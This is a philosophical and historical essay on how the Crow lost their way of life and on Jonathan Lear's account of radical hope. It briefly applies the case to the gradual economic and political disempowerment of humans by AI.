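# Loss of meaning when a people's way of life ends, and what it can tell us about displacement by AI

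## The question and the terms it needs

Many peoples have outlived their way of life. Some were conquered or lost their land, and others lost an animal or an industry on which everything else depended. The survivors, often numerous, could no longer do what their parents had raised them to do and had little say in what came next. Anthropologists, philosophers, epidemiologists and economists have studied such peoples, mostly without reading each other. In the last few years, writers on artificial intelligence have taken an interest too, because AI systems might one day do so much of the world's work and make so many of its decisions that people, though alive and perhaps rich, would no longer shape their own history. What happens to people who survive but lose that role, and can the past cases help us understand what displacement by AI would do?

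The case philosophers discuss most is that of the Crow, a people of the northern Great Plains who also call themselves Apsáalooke. Under pressure from the United States, they gave up buffalo hunting and settled on a reservation in Montana towards the end of the nineteenth century. Looking back in the 1920s, their chief Plenty Coups said "After this nothing happened". The philosopher Jonathan Lear wrote *Radical Hope* (2006) about what he might have meant.

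The philosopher Charles Taylor, who reviewed that book in The New York Review of Books in 2007, wrote that many of the Crow survive "but their culture is gone". Lear's later account is hard to reconcile with this. In an interview, the University of Notre Dame's *Radical Hope Retrospective*, he recalls presenting the book on the Crow reservation to a packed room of students, teachers and elders. The elders wanted practical advice. They asked Lear, who is Jewish, how the Jews had managed not to die out, because they did not know whether the Crow would still be there in fifty years. Some years later a Crow curator, Nina Sanders, put on an exhibition at the Field Museum in Chicago that included work by many living Crow artists. A particular set of activities and standards ended in the nineteenth century, but the Crow people survived, and so did some of what they cared about.

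### Ways of life, and who decides about them

A people's way of life consists of the activities, roles and standards by which its members judge a life good or bad. According to Nader Chokr's review of *Radical Hope*, Lear starts from the idea that human beings necessarily inhabit some way of life, and so are all vulnerable to losing it.

This is a bigger loss than a career. Taylor asks his readers to picture a computer designer, a champion footballer or a concert violinist whose entire field vanishes overnight. That would be a hard blow, but the person could still be a husband or wife, earn money, or work for a church or a political movement, and success in those things has little to do with success in the lost profession. A Crow warrior's roles were not separate in this way. Children took their names from a famous man's exploit, women drew honour from their husbands' deeds, and people prayed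 mainly for success in war. Taylor asks what it means to be a father if you can't hand on the skills of a warrior.

Self-authorship is a people's power to shape its own future through its own decisions. In *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, the political philosopher Anna Stilz (2015) clarifies this idea by distinguishing people's role as "takers" of their institutions, who live better or worse under them, from their role as "makers", who create and maintain them with others. A humane colonial governor might treat his subjects well but give them no part in creating or maintaining their institutions.

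Sovereignty and self-government are narrower than self-authorship, and easy to confuse with it and with each other. Sovereignty is supreme political authority over a territory, recognized by other states. This definition follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Sovereignty*, which adds that a sovereign has a right to command, not just the force to compel. Self-government is a community's control of its own institutions, such as schools, courts and health services, whether or not it is sovereign.

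Greenland has self-government but not sovereignty. According to the Danish Prime Minister's Office's page *Greenland*, Greenlanders elect their own parliament under an act that came into force in June 2009, and that parliament makes the law in every field it has taken over from Denmark. They run their own public finances and, since 2010, their mineral resources, and they may take over the police and the lower courts when they choose. Foreign policy, defence, the currency, nationality and the Supreme Court stay with the Danish realm. The act also sets out how Greenland could become independent, and only then would it assume sovereignty over its territory.

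The Bureau of Indian Affairs' *Frequently Asked Questions* uses "tribal sovereignty" for the self-government of the 574 federally recognized tribes. These tribes pass and enforce laws, levy taxes and decide who is a member, but they cannot make war, conduct foreign relations or issue currency, and Congress and the federal courts can cut back their powers. Under the definitions above, this is self-government rather than sovereignty. The American term still fits in one respect, because the tribes governed themselves long before the United States existed and Congress did not grant them these powers.

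Neither sovereignty nor self-government guarantees self-authorship. A state can keep its borders and its seat at the United Nations while its citizens lose any real influence over its future. Some writers on AI worry about this possibility.

### Gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation step by step. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term. It argues that economies and governments now serve people tolerably well partly because people can vote, strike and choose what to buy. A less visible and probably larger reason is that these institutions cannot run without people. About 60 percent of US output goes to pay for labour and about 70 percent is consumer spending, so firms mostly sell to people who earn their money by working. Governments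 need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate, and even a dictator needs police. If AI did the work, generated the tax revenue and guarded the state, a government that neglected its people would lose much less by it. The paper's nearest existing parallel is the "rentier state", which is funded by oil or similar income instead of taxes and so has less reason to listen to its citizens. People could lose influence in this way without anyone planning it, because firms and governments that insisted on keeping humans in charge would fall behind those that did not.

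Kulveit and colleagues compare one version of this future with the position of Indigenous cultures in North America today. In what they call absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food, land or energy in an economy that no longer serves their needs. In relative disempowerment, the milder outcome, people may be richer than ever, and they still hold elections, but the important decisions are made elsewhere. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a similar condition, in which humans stay numerous and prosperous but have no meaningful influence over the direction of their civilization. It calls this condition "permanent" only if they have also lost every realistic means of regaining that influence.

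This is a forecast from incentives, and not everyone accepts it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) takes the scenario seriously but expects an intermediate stage, in which people working alone first lose out to teams of people and AI assistants. In its account, the harm depends on how far the assistants move those teams away from human values. The history of the Crow or the Welsh coalfield might help us judge how bad relative disempowerment would be for the people living through it, though it can't settle whether gradual disempowerment will happen. How bad it would be is far from obvious, since plenty of people already have next to no influence on the course of civilization and do not seem to mind.

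### Three losses that usually came together

The difficulty is that peoples seldom lost self-authorship alone. Most of the peoples in question suffered three losses within a few decades. They lost their livelihood, and often their health. They lost self-government, as agents of another state took over their land, their courts and their children's schooling. They also lost their shared standards for telling a good life from a wasted one.

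With the Crow, the three are almost impossible to separate by date. The buffalo disappeared, and they had been the main source of food. Congress stopped making treaties with Indian tribes in 1871, and from 1887 it pushed to divide reservations into individual plots. According to the Bureau of Indian Affairs, thousands of acres passed out of Indian hands through this policy. War between the tribes ended in the same period, so Crow men could no longer show their worth through deeds in war. Someone who found misery on the reservation in 1900 could not have told from that alone which of these changes had caused it.

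Taylor's review has this problem. He attributes demoralization, alcohol and drug abuse, domestic violence and early school-leaving among Indigenous peoples to "closing down a culture". A few lines later he says governments made things worse by setting up badly run reservations, which is about the loss of self-government. Poverty alone could explain much of his list, so the list doesn't show that losing their culture caused these harms, though he may be right that it did.

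The lesson for AI depends on what caused the damage to the Crow. If hunger and disease did nearly all of it, the Crow's experience offers little guidance for a future in which machines produce plenty of everything, except that the plenty should be shared. If the damage came from losing self-government, money would not be enough, and people would need institutions they control. If it came from the collapse of shared standards, someone with a good income and an effective vote could still be badly off, because nothing they could do would count as doing well.

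What makes the problem tractable at all is that the losses did not come in the same proportions everywhere.

| People or place | When | What ended |
|---|---|---|
| Crow (Apsáalooke), Montana | Late 19th century | Buffalo hunting and intertribal war, with the honours that went with them |
| Other buffalo-hunting peoples of the Great Plains | Mostly 1870s and 1880s | The herds that fed, clothed and housed them |
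| Peoples of the Americas and the Pacific under colonial conquest | From 1492 | Independence, and in many places land and ceremonies |
| First Nations in British Columbia | From the second half of the 19th century | Control of their own government, land and schooling |
| Native Hawaiians | 1893–1898 | The Hawaiian kingdom |
| Jews | 70 CE | The Temple in Jerusalem, with its sacrifices and priestly offices |
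| Mining and manufacturing towns in Britain and the United States | Second half of the 20th century | The industry that employed the town |

The last row is a milder case than the others. A miner whose pit closed kept his citizenship and his vote, and no foreign power took his children away to school. Taylor mentions that mining villages in Wales and West Virginia went through a much less drastic version of the Crow's experience. Such cases are useful because people lost an occupation that had organized their whole town but kept most of their political rights, so conquest cannot explain whatever went wrong afterwards.

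### What the evidence has to answer

Stilz argues that depriving a people of self-authorship is at least wrong, even without poverty and violence, whether or not it is also harmful. Some colonial regimes killed on a huge scale, and up to half the inhabitants of the Congo died under the personal rule of King Leopold of Belgium. But if such abuses were the only objection to colonialism, a reformed colony that protected everyone's basic rights would be unobjectionable, and Stilz thinks most people will not accept this. To test whether such a colony lacks only the vote, she imagines that in 2011 France overthrew the Libyan dictator Muammar Qaddafi, annexed the country, governed it justly and gave every Libyan the same political rights as a Parisian. The Libyans still seem to have a complaint. Ireland is a similar real case, since it elected members to the British parliament from 1801 until independence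 in 1922, and large numbers of Irish people still wanted to leave. Stilz concludes that people need to be able to affirm their institutions as a project of their own, and that good treatment and the vote do not always make this possible.

The argument rests on intuitions about cases, and Stilz concedes that a determined opponent can simply deny that benevolent colonialism is wrong. Applying the argument to AI raises a further problem, because it is possible to wrong people without making their lives measurably worse. The imaginary Libyans might have a valid grievance and still live long, cheerful lives. To find out whether people in a roughly similar position get sick, drink, or lose interest in the future, we need evidence from cases in which incomes held up, or in which equally poor communities differed in how much they controlled.

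Even a severe harm might be temporary. The transitional generation is the people who grew up under one way of life and must live under another. They can be expected to suffer most, since they measure themselves by standards they can no longer meet. The harm may end with them, because their grandchildren never learned to live by those standards. Taylor thinks the damage passes down, through children who leave school early and repeat their parents' troubles, but he gives no figures. Stilz gives an example that points the other way. American planters overthrew the Hawaiian monarchy in 1893 and the United States annexed the islands five years later, yet when Hawaii eventually voted on statehood, 93 percent were in favour. She infers that a political union that began in conquest can gain real acceptance over time. The vote is weak evidence that Native Hawaiians in particular accepted the union,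 because they were by then a minority in the islands and the ballot did not offer independence.

It is also unclear what it would mean for the harm to end. Kulveit and colleagues grant that culture shapes what people want as well as reflecting it. A generation that has never had a say over its future may not miss having one, and may report being content. One could take this as proof that the harm is over, or as the most complete form of it. Rates of illness and early death are easier to interpret than reports of contentment, which is one reason to rely on them, though they leave a good deal out.

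Finally, can meaning be rebuilt without regaining control? Nancy Sherman, in *The Fate of a Warrior Culture*, asks what it means for a nation to go on when the concepts it lived by are gone, and any claim of recovery needs some answer to that. Taylor holds that a programme from outside can help only if it supports a project the group has taken up for itself, which suggests that some control comes first. The record is hard to interpret because cultural revival and political gains have tended to happen together. In the United States, for instance, a 1975 law let tribes run many of the programmes that federal officials had run for them, and tribes that have since revived a language or a ceremony have usually done so with the support of their own government. The most informative cases would be peoples who kept or remade a shared idea of a good life while others still ruled them. If there are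 none, then the most worrying part of the scenario in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* is its permanence, since people who could never regain control could never rebuild meaning either.

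## How the Crow lost the use of their ideas of courage and honour

In the middle of the nineteenth century the Crow followed the buffalo through the Yellowstone country of what is now southern Montana, travelling in bands that each had a chief. They fought the Sioux, Cheyenne and Arapaho, whom white settlement was pushing into the same hunting grounds. Plenty Coups, born in 1848, lived like this until he was about thirty-five. Frederick Krieg's *Chief Plenty Coups* (1966) describes how quickly this way of life ended. In 1876 Plenty Coups and some 135 other Crow scouted for General George Crook's army against the Sioux. Settlers moved in behind the army, and by the time the railway arrived in 1882 the buffalo had all but disappeared. The Crow now depended on government rations, which tied them to the agency that distributed the food, and the United States outlawed war between the tribes. The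 Crow lost their way of life even though they had fought on the winning side and no American army had defeated them.

Plenty Coups told his life story in the late 1920s to Frank Linderman, a white writer, through an interpreter and in sign language. The story was published in 1930 as *American*. The 2002 edition, *Plenty-coups, chief of the Crows*, has an introduction by two members of the Crow Nation, Barney Old Coyote Jr. and Phenocia Bauerle. Linderman also wrote *Pretty-shield*, the life of a Crow medicine woman of roughly the same generation.

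Plenty Coups ended his story at the point when the buffalo went away. He told Linderman that he could say much more about war and horse-stealing, but that when the buffalo left, his people's hearts fell to the ground. He then made the remark that Lear took up, that after this nothing happened, but within a few lines he also said that something did happen. There was little singing anywhere, he said, and besides, Linderman already knew that part of his life: "You saw what happened to us when the buffalo went away."

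### What it took to count a coup

Counting coups is the Crow practice of earning and publicly reciting recognized acts of bravery against an enemy. To qualify as a chief, a man had to touch an enemy in combat, take a horse tied up in an enemy camp, snatch a bow or gun from an enemy in a fight, and lead a war party, which the Crow called carrying the pipe. Krieg credits Plenty Coups, a chief at twenty-five, with four touches, four horses, five weapons and eleven war parties.

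Some of these are strange ways to beat an enemy, since shooting a man is much safer than getting close enough to touch him first. Lear's explanation, which Charles Taylor sets out in The New York Review of Books, is about territory. A people who follow herds have no fixed border to fortify, but they must keep rivals away from the animals wherever the herd goes. A Crow warrior marked a border by driving a coup-stick into the ground in front of the enemy, and he then had to hold that line or die there. Striking an enemy before killing him served the same purpose, because it forced the man to acknowledge the Crow claim while he was still alive.

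A coup therefore required an enemy who understood what was happening, a fight with something at stake, and people at home who would listen to the recital and could judge it.

### How Lear gets from coups to everything else

Lear wants to take Plenty Coups's remark as the most radical claim the words could make, and ask what would have to be the case for it to be true. The obvious reading is that Plenty Coups was depressed or grieving, but Lear thinks this turns a claim about the world into one about an old man's state of mind. Treating the remark as a figure of speech for the end of an era may also be too quick.

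Lear starts from the difference between failing and being unable to try. A warrior who plants his stick and then runs away has failed. After intertribal war ended, a Crow man could still push a stick into the ground, but he had no enemy to face and no hunting ground to defend, so he could not count coups even badly. Lear compares two customers who want a buffalo burger. The first orders one, and a waiter tells her that the last buffalo was eaten a week ago. The second lives after people have given up restaurants, so nothing she says could count as ordering.

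Losing one practice in this way need not be a catastrophe. Europeans can no longer win honour by jousting, and few of them mind. But Lear argues that hunting and war organized everything else the Crow did. He relies on Robert Lowie, an anthropologist who visited the Crow early in the twentieth century. Lowie described the Sun Dance as a prayer for revenge, and wrote that nothing did more to send out a war party than a woman's lament for her dead son. If most of what the Crow did got its point from hunting and fighting, most of it lost its point at about the same time. Lear uses the term "cultural devastation" for this collapse of the activities and standards that gave a people's acts their meaning.

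People still ate, quarrelled, married and died on the reservation, but Lear takes the chief to mean by a happening something that had a place in a story of Crow success or failure. Lear writes of a "breakdown of the fields in which occurrences occur", meaning that the Crow had lost the concepts they needed to tell such a story about the present.

The Crow lost the use of their idea of courage in the same way. Philosophers call a concept "thick" when applying it both praises something and describes it in detail. Crow courage was thick because it meant acts such as holding the line at a planted stick or riding in to touch an armed man. Once those acts were gone, a young man who wanted to be brave had nothing in particular to do, and it was no longer clear what would make someone an outstanding chief. Even Pretty Shield, who had never been a warrior, said that she was trying "to live a life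 I do not understand", which is close to Lear's thesis. Taylor, who quotes her without giving her name, hears confusion mixed with shame in her words.

The weakest step in Lear's argument is the one from war to everything else. Lowie arrived about twenty years after the last raids, so he must have learned about Crow warfare largely from people's memories, and old men who had won honours in war had good reason to put it at the centre of Crow life. Crow women also raised children and healed the sick, both before the reservation and on it. It is hard to believe that this work had counted as living well only because it supported the men's fighting. If it had its own standards, some of them survived, and Lear can conclude only that the kinds of events that made a warrior's life worth telling stopped happening. That would still be very bad for a society that gave warriors so much of its attention.

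Some evidence also suggests that Plenty Coups himself kept using the idea of courage. Krieg quotes, from a writer he does not name, a speech the chief made when his people were living off the agency's food. He told them that self-pity had stolen their courage and that they should stop mourning the old days, clean out their lodges and go to work. If the speech is genuine, he had no trouble saying what courage required on a reservation. He may have stretched the word's meaning to do so, which is roughly what Lear thinks he did.

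### A horse raid before and after

Horse-taking shows the change better than the coup-stick, because Crow men kept riding out to take horses for several years after the buffalo were gone.

Around 1870, a young Crow might slip into a Piegan camp at night, cut loose a horse that its owner had tied up close by, and get it home. He would then have done one of the four deeds, and he could recite it in public for the rest of his life. The Piegans, a Blackfoot people who did the same to the Crow, would understand what he had done and try to retaliate.

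By the early 1880s officials were asking about horse raiding as a crime to be punished. In 1883 a Senate subcommittee visited the reservation, and a senator asked Plenty Coups whether Indians punished other Indians for stealing white men's horses. He replied that the Crow followed Indian horse thieves and killed them, but pointed their guns away when the thief was white. The following February, Piegans took horses belonging to the Crow and to settlers near Park City. Plenty Coups, a few other Crow and four white men rode after them all night in bitter cold. Two of the white men and two Piegans died in the fight, and the party recovered about sixty horses.

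A settler who had lost a valuable stallion then claimed its price from the government, on the theory that Indians were the government's wards. Plenty Coups supplied an affidavit in which, according to Krieg, he described himself as a farmer and stockgrower as well as a chief. He also complained about the white men's conduct, and said he would rather have fought the Piegans without such inexperienced help. He was still judging the men as a warrior would, but he had to do it in an affidavit for a compensation claim.

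Then in September 1887 a young medicine man called Wraps His Tail, better known to whites as Sword Bearer, led a party made up mostly of teenagers against the Blackfoot, who had been raiding Crow herds. They came home without losing a man, bringing the stolen horses and several Blackfoot ones. According to a post by the Native American Netroots group on Daily Kos, returning Crow raiders announced a victory by riding round the camp, but this party rode round the government agent's house, firing into the air. The agent ordered their arrest for horse stealing. By Crow standards, Sword Bearer had just done one of the four deeds by leading a successful war party. In early November soldiers with light artillery attacked the camp where he and his followers had gathered, and a Crow policeman shot him dead after he surrendered.

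The post is not a scholarly source, and Swaim (2025) found in *Troublesome Medicine Man* that newspapers of the time used the affair to pursue their own agendas and printed inaccurate information about it. Accounts also differ on the number of dead. The American Historical Association (1988) called Sword Bearer the only fatality, while others give seven Crow dead and one soldier. Accounts agree more about the motive. At a centenary conference reported by the association, the historian Allen Clark said the young men resented no longer being able to win war honours, and Four Points Press' *Cultures Commune in Crow Country* describes them as born too late to earn respect in that way.

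The affair supports only part of Lear's account. The raiders faced an enemy, took a risk and succeeded, and they knew what they had done, so in 1887 a young man could still try for a coup. But nobody in authority would treat the raid as one. The agent saw it as theft, the chiefs had opposed it, and Plenty Coups sent the Crow police to look for its leader. This looks like a ban backed by artillery, which is different from a concept ceasing to apply. Lear could reply that the ban leads to the concept ceasing to apply, because if nobody with standing will honour a raid and soldiers pursue anyone who goes on one, raiding will end within a generation.

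The Crow still knew how to honour Sword Bearer, though. In 1888 a Crow artist, Takes Away the Enemy, made a ledger drawing of him. According to Distinctly Montana, warrior artists of the reservation period typically recorded who fought in each exploit, against whom, with what outcome and at what odds. At the centenary the Crow put up a marker by their tribal court, and singers from Lodge Grass performed Sword Bearer's honour song. So the Crow kept up the public telling of coups after they had lost the chance to earn new ones.

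### Impossible or unintelligible?

Hubert Dreyfus (2009), in *Comments on Jonathan Lear’s Radical Hope*, objects that Lear runs two disasters together. A way of life can become impossible, as when someone loses the person they love. Or it can become unintelligible, as when someone falls out of love and can no longer see what the attraction was. The bereaved lover is prone to nostalgia and wants the other person back. The one who has fallen out of love would find that embarrassing. (Dreyfus uses "cultural devastation" for the first condition only and calls the second "cultural collapse", so his terms do not match Lear's.)

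By this test, both of Lear's customers want something that is merely impossible, because people can long for restaurants just as they can long for buffalo. As a real case of unintelligibility, Dreyfus imagines someone who built her life around buffalo burgers and then became a crusading vegetarian, disgusted that anyone would order one. He asks what Chief Plenty Coups meant when he laid his coup-stick at the Tomb of the Unknown Soldier in Arlington in 1921. Was he saying that a life of heroic fighting was no longer possible, or that he could no longer see why people would fight over land and scalp each other?

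On the evidence, he meant that it was no longer possible. He offered to tell Linderman a good deal more about war. When the United States entered the First World War, he urged young Crow men to enlist, as Time's *Aborigine* reported from Linderman's book. These actions suggest he still admired fighting. The difference affects what we should expect to happen next. Taggart (2015), in *Cultural devastation vs. cultural collapse*, says that Dreyfus expects fanaticism and nihilism where a people can no longer make sense of its past at all. People who still admire their old life are more likely to miss it, and they might take up parts of it again if circumstances allowed.

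Taylor's reading falls somewhere in between. He uses "radical impossibility" to mean that people can't even attempt the act. A Crow man in 1870 could try to count a coup and fail, but by 1900 he could not even try. Dreyfus asks about a Crow man who no longer saw why anyone had wanted to count coups, and there is little sign that Plenty Coups was such a man.

Lear replied in *Response to Hubert Dreyfus and Nancy Sherman* (2009) that a breakdown in practical intelligibility is easy to overlook because people tend to frame the problem in terms of theoretical reason. In a talk to a Heidegger reading group, recorded in the notes *Spring, Week 5 Meeting* (2008), he distinguished three cases. In the first two, a woman finds that her own marriage, or marriage in general, no longer makes sense to her. Both are facts about her psychology, as falling out of love would be. In the third, the rulers of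 an imagined city, modelled on Plato's *Republic*, have abolished intimacy and sexual reproduction. A citizen there might remember well what marriage was and have nothing against it, but she couldn't use the idea to understand herself as married or to decide what to do next. On this view, an old Crow warrior understood counting coups as a piece of the past, but it gave him no guidance about how to go on living.

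This answers Dreyfus, though mostly by giving "unintelligible" a weaker meaning than his. It also helps with a worry that Chokr's review of *Radical Hope* raises and leaves open. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that we cannot make sense of a conceptual scheme as something separate from the content it organizes, and Lear seems to describe such a scheme when he writes of a lost framework in which events had meaning. If the Crow could still understand their old concepts in theory, and Lear's readers can understand them too, his argument may not need such a scheme. But this makes his claim less dramatic, because many people have ideals they can't act on. The Crow would differ in having lost the use of so many ideals at once, and the evidence for that is Lowie's description of a society in which war was part of every aspect of life.

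Nancy Sherman's comments raise a different difficulty, about how anyone could tell whether the Crow had carried on. She reads *Radical Hope* as ethics in the first person plural, in which the Crow ask what good living is for us and Lear listens as their "analyst". She sees the questions as partly Wittgenstein's. Carrying on a practice means doing the same thing again, and the people in it need some shared sense of what counts as the same. If they have lost the marks they used to judge this by, it is unclear what would count as carrying on or stopping.

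There are real Crow cases to test this on. Joe Medicine Crow, the tribal historian who interviewed two survivors of the Sword Bearer fight in 1950, had served in the American army in Germany. By his own account in *Counting Coup* (2006), while there he did all four deeds required of a chief, including running off SS officers' horses, and Crow elders recognized the deeds when he described them back home. He had a war, an enemy and an audience, although the Germans presumably didn't know what the deeds meant.

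The other case applies the concept more loosely. When Nina Sanders's exhibition opened in Chicago, a Crow leader told her, "You have counted coups today." Lear had watched her fight for a year over the show's design, and in the University of Notre Dame interview he takes the words literally. He says that Sanders is a warrior and did count coups, though Plenty Coups could never have imagined it. She had an audience and opponents of a sort, but nobody was going to kill her, and a sceptic might call the remark a graceful compliment. Still, the Crow decide what counts as a coup, so a Crow leader's statement at a public ceremony is some evidence that she counted one. Given cases like these, it would be wrong to read Lear as saying that the concept had lost its application for good. He himself speaks of it coming back to a new life after a hundred years.

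### Whether Crow history stopped

Historians make the more basic objection that a great deal did happen. The senators who came in 1883 really wanted the Crow to give up a large part of their reservation, and all the chiefs opposed this. In the winter of 1884–85, a syndicate of Colorado stockmen tried to lease the entire reservation for very little money. Most of the chiefs signed, but then testified that they had not understood the terms and had feared for their rations. The businessmen of Billings sided with them, and the lease fell through.

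Plenty Coups was a working politician. At a council in March 1890, where thirteen chiefs spoke, he wanted the cattlemen on Crow land to hire Crow for half their workforce, at white men's wages, and he wanted the Crow to sell hay to whites instead of buying it from them. A year later he went to Fort Custer with about 1,000 people to protest against further grazing leases. If that newspaper figure is right, they were nearly a third of the tribe, which the 1885 census put at 3,123. Krieg's list of the things he left at his death includes a cheap suitcase full of letters, some from senators and tribal attorneys about laws affecting the Crow. The Crow decided for themselves who belonged to the tribe, and one letter was from a woman in California who appealed to him because the tribal council had refused to enrol the descendants of a certain fur-trade family.

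The historian Frederick Hoxie goes further in *Parading Through History* (1995). In his account, the Crow became a political nation largely on the reservation, as the leaders of separate bands learned to act together in dealing with Washington. Families and ceremonies carried on, and Crow Fair, which began in 1904 as a farm show with the agent's backing, grew into a large gathering that the Crow still hold every August. *The Heartbeat of Wounded Knee* (2019), by the Ojibwe writer David Treuer, makes a similar case for Native America as a whole, against the habit of ending its history with the massacre of 1890. The Anishinaabe writer Gerald Vizenor uses the word "survivance" for what that habit leaves out, which is Native people's active presence in their own continuing stories, as opposed to bare survival or victimhood. From this point of view, a famous book that rests on a chief's statement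 that nothing happened seems suspect, because it makes him a witness to his own people's absence.

Lear answers that he was never writing history. In the University of Notre Dame interview, he says he does not know what Plenty Coups meant and is not trying to find out. He asks what the chief might have meant if he was trying to say something true. Readers have found the book hard to classify. After Lear's death in 2025, a historian who had taught it at Northwestern recalled on Leiter Reports (2025) that the class discussed whether it was history, some kind of anthropology or something else.

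The answer works as a defence, but it limits how others can use the book. If Lear describes only what cultural devastation would be, his account of the Crow is not evidence that it happened, let alone that it made anyone ill or wretched. He also does not entirely avoid factual claims. He says he tried to let the known facts constrain him, and the book would be much less moving if readers thought the tribe was invented.

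The lease fights don't refute him either. People can be busy defending their land and still feel that nothing they do is what they were raised to do. When Plenty Coups told Linderman the story of his life, he left out more than forty years of reservation politics, a fair amount of it successful. Perhaps he thought it didn't count, or perhaps he skipped it because, as he said, Linderman already knew that part.

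## How Plenty Coups acted without knowing what a good life would be

If a Crow leader in the 1870s could see that the hunting and fighting would soon end, what should he have told a ten-year-old boy to become? People usually decide what to do by starting from an idea of doing well and working backward. Aristotle, whom Lear follows here, adds that a good upbringing teaches people to see what a situation calls for. A Crow upbringing taught men when to charge and when to hold a line, which didn't help answer this question. Adults in any culture teach children to make good use of the possibilities the adults know, but don't prepare them for the loss of those possibilities. Lear calls this the culture's "blind spot."

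A leader in this position could stick to the old standards until someone killed him. He could take over the settlers' idea of success, which would give him goals but no reason of his own to think them worthwhile. Or he could conclude that nothing was worth doing. On Lear's account, Plenty Coups found another option in a dream he had as a boy.

### The dream and the policy

In the late 1850s, when he was nine or eleven (accounts differ), Plenty Coups went off alone to fast and seek a vision, as Crow boys did. He saw buffalo pour out of a hole in the ground, cover the plains and vanish. Strange spotted animals with odd tails then came out and took their place. He saw himself as an old man living near a spring. Then a storm blew down every tree in a forest except one, the home of a chickadee, a small songbird that the Crow admired for listening well.

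Plenty Coups told his dream to the elders. Shuvera, in *The Chickadee Dream*, reports that Yellow-Bear, the wisest of them, took it to mean that the buffalo would disappear and white men would control the country. Yellow-Bear said that the tribes that had fought the whites had all lost, but that by listening like the chickadee "we may escape this and keep our lands". A chickadee-person is weak in body but strong in mind, and listens wherever others discuss their successes and failures. Shuvera stresses that the boy did not have to work out the meaning alone, because once he had told the dream, interpreting it and acting on it became the tribe's responsibility.

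Linderman wrote this down about seventy years later. The Montana Historical Society calls him an absolutely trustworthy recorder who always checked his interpreter's translation through sign language. That guards against mistranslation but not against hindsight. Plenty Coups was by then an old man who had watched cattle replace the buffalo, and he might have remembered the dream as clearer than it was. Lear's argument can work even if the dream wasn't prophetic, but the elders must have drawn their lesson before they knew how things would turn out, and his evidence for that is largely the chief's memory.

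The policy began with the alliance against the Sioux. *Hearing Native Voices*, a Montana Office of Public Instruction teaching unit that reprints speeches from the period, gives Plenty Coups's reasons. He said that the Sioux, Cheyenne and Arapaho outnumbered the Crow and always combined against them, and that the whites were too many to fight. The Crow had been fighting the three tribes anyway, and "might as well do so now". He remarked that the complete destruction of their old enemies would please the Crow, but then denied that they had acted out of love for the white man or hatred of the Sioux. He said this was the only course that might save their country.

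Plenty Coups then urged young Crow to study, at universities if they could. He said of the white man, "If we learn what he knows, he can never oppress us again." Plenty Coups had been to Washington as early as 1880, and in the early twentieth century, according to Taylor in The New York Review of Books, he led several delegations of tribal attorneys there to defend the land. Robert Yellowtail, a Crow who had gone to boarding school as a child, interpreted for Plenty Coups and also argued the tribe's case himself. In 1919 Yellowtail told a Senate committee that the reservation was a "semisovereign nation". The next year Congress passed the Crow Act, which divided most of the remaining land among members of the tribe instead of opening it to homesteaders.

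### From listening to hope

The advice to listen like a chickadee is unusual because it doesn't name a goal. As Lear reads it, its only substantive commitment is that if people listen and learn from others in the right way, something good will come of it, even after their world has collapsed. Someone who accepts this can start acting right away, for example by finding out how white men win lawsuits, though he can't yet say what kind of life he is working toward. The advice was also recognizably Crow. Seeking a vision was an established practice, and the chickadee already had a place in it, so a person could follow the advice without feeling that he had gone over to the whites.

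Lear then asks what attitude would make it reasonable to live like this. Such a person must believe that a good life will again be possible for the Crow, while admitting that he lacks the concepts to describe it. Lear calls this attitude radical hope. Plenty Coups could hope only that the Crow would do well by standards nobody had worked out yet, whereas a farmer who hopes for rain knows what he is hoping for. The University of Chicago Magazine describes the attitude as being willing to accept what can never be restored and open to forms of flourishing that no one can foresee.

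Plenty Coups had a religious reason to believe that such a good was coming, since the Crow saw themselves as under God's protection. Lear doesn't want the hope to depend on that belief. He argues more generally that human beings are finite and always long for things they only partly understand, so reaching for a good they cannot describe is a normal part of life. Students do this when they set out to get an education, but the Crow had to do it with almost everything at once. Taylor doubts whether the hope can last without faith in something, such as God, history or human resilience. The Crow case can't settle this because Plenty Coups had such faith.

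Lear also has to explain how acting on this hope could be courageous. Aristotle thought of courage mainly as a battlefield virtue between cowardice and rashness. Lear also places it between those extremes but no longer ties it to battle. For him, a coward is afraid to look at what is happening, and a rash person lashes out because it feels better than waiting. A courageous person looks, accepts the risk of being badly wrong about what is good, and acts anyway. Philosophers would call this a "thin" concept because it no longer specifies any particular deeds, so a young Crow could live up to it in a lawyer's office. It may be too thin, since almost any sensible persistence under uncertainty would qualify, and a Crow warrior of 1860 might have denied that it was courage at all.

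A bigger difficulty is that Plenty Coups often knew what he wanted. In his speech of March 1890 he asked for wagons, ploughs and mowing machines, and said that the Crow might own cattle one day: "if we don't our children will." He wanted the alliance in order to keep the land and survive the Sioux, reasons that any Crow chief of his grandfather's time would have understood. Lear can reply that ploughs and land are means, and that nobody yet knew what would make a farmer's life admirable by Crow standards. I think that is right, but radical hope then explains less of what Plenty Coups did.

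 The policy itself needed mostly good sense. The hope was needed to believe that a life under it could be worth living.

### Optimism, wishful thinking and Sitting Bull

Plenty Coups looked hard at his situation and accepted that the old life was finished, whereas optimists expect things to turn out well, often without looking very hard. His hope also allowed for failure, as Taylor thinks any real hope must, since people don't hope for something they are sure of.

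Wishful thinking is harder to rule out, because Plenty Coups wanted the Crow to survive. Lear's test is roughly whether a belief helps people deal with their situation or avoid it. The chickadee dream does well on this test, because most of it was bad news and the way out that Yellow-Bear saw in it required years of work by the Crow themselves. Lear's example of failing the test is the Ghost Dance, which he connects with Sitting Bull. Its followers expected the dead and the buffalo to return.

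Sitting Bull, the Hunkpapa Sioux leader, thought it dishonourable to cooperate with the government. In 1867 he said he would rather have bullet holes in his skin than deal with people who made a brave haul manure. In the winter after the Little Bighorn he said, "Now we are poor but we are free." Lear says that Sitting Bull and Plenty Coups both deserve respect and that he does not want to decide between them. His readers have mostly favoured Plenty Coups. Nader Chokr, reviewing Lear, takes the book to show that events vindicated Plenty Coups and not Sitting Bull, and Taylor concludes that Plenty Coups was more rooted in reality.

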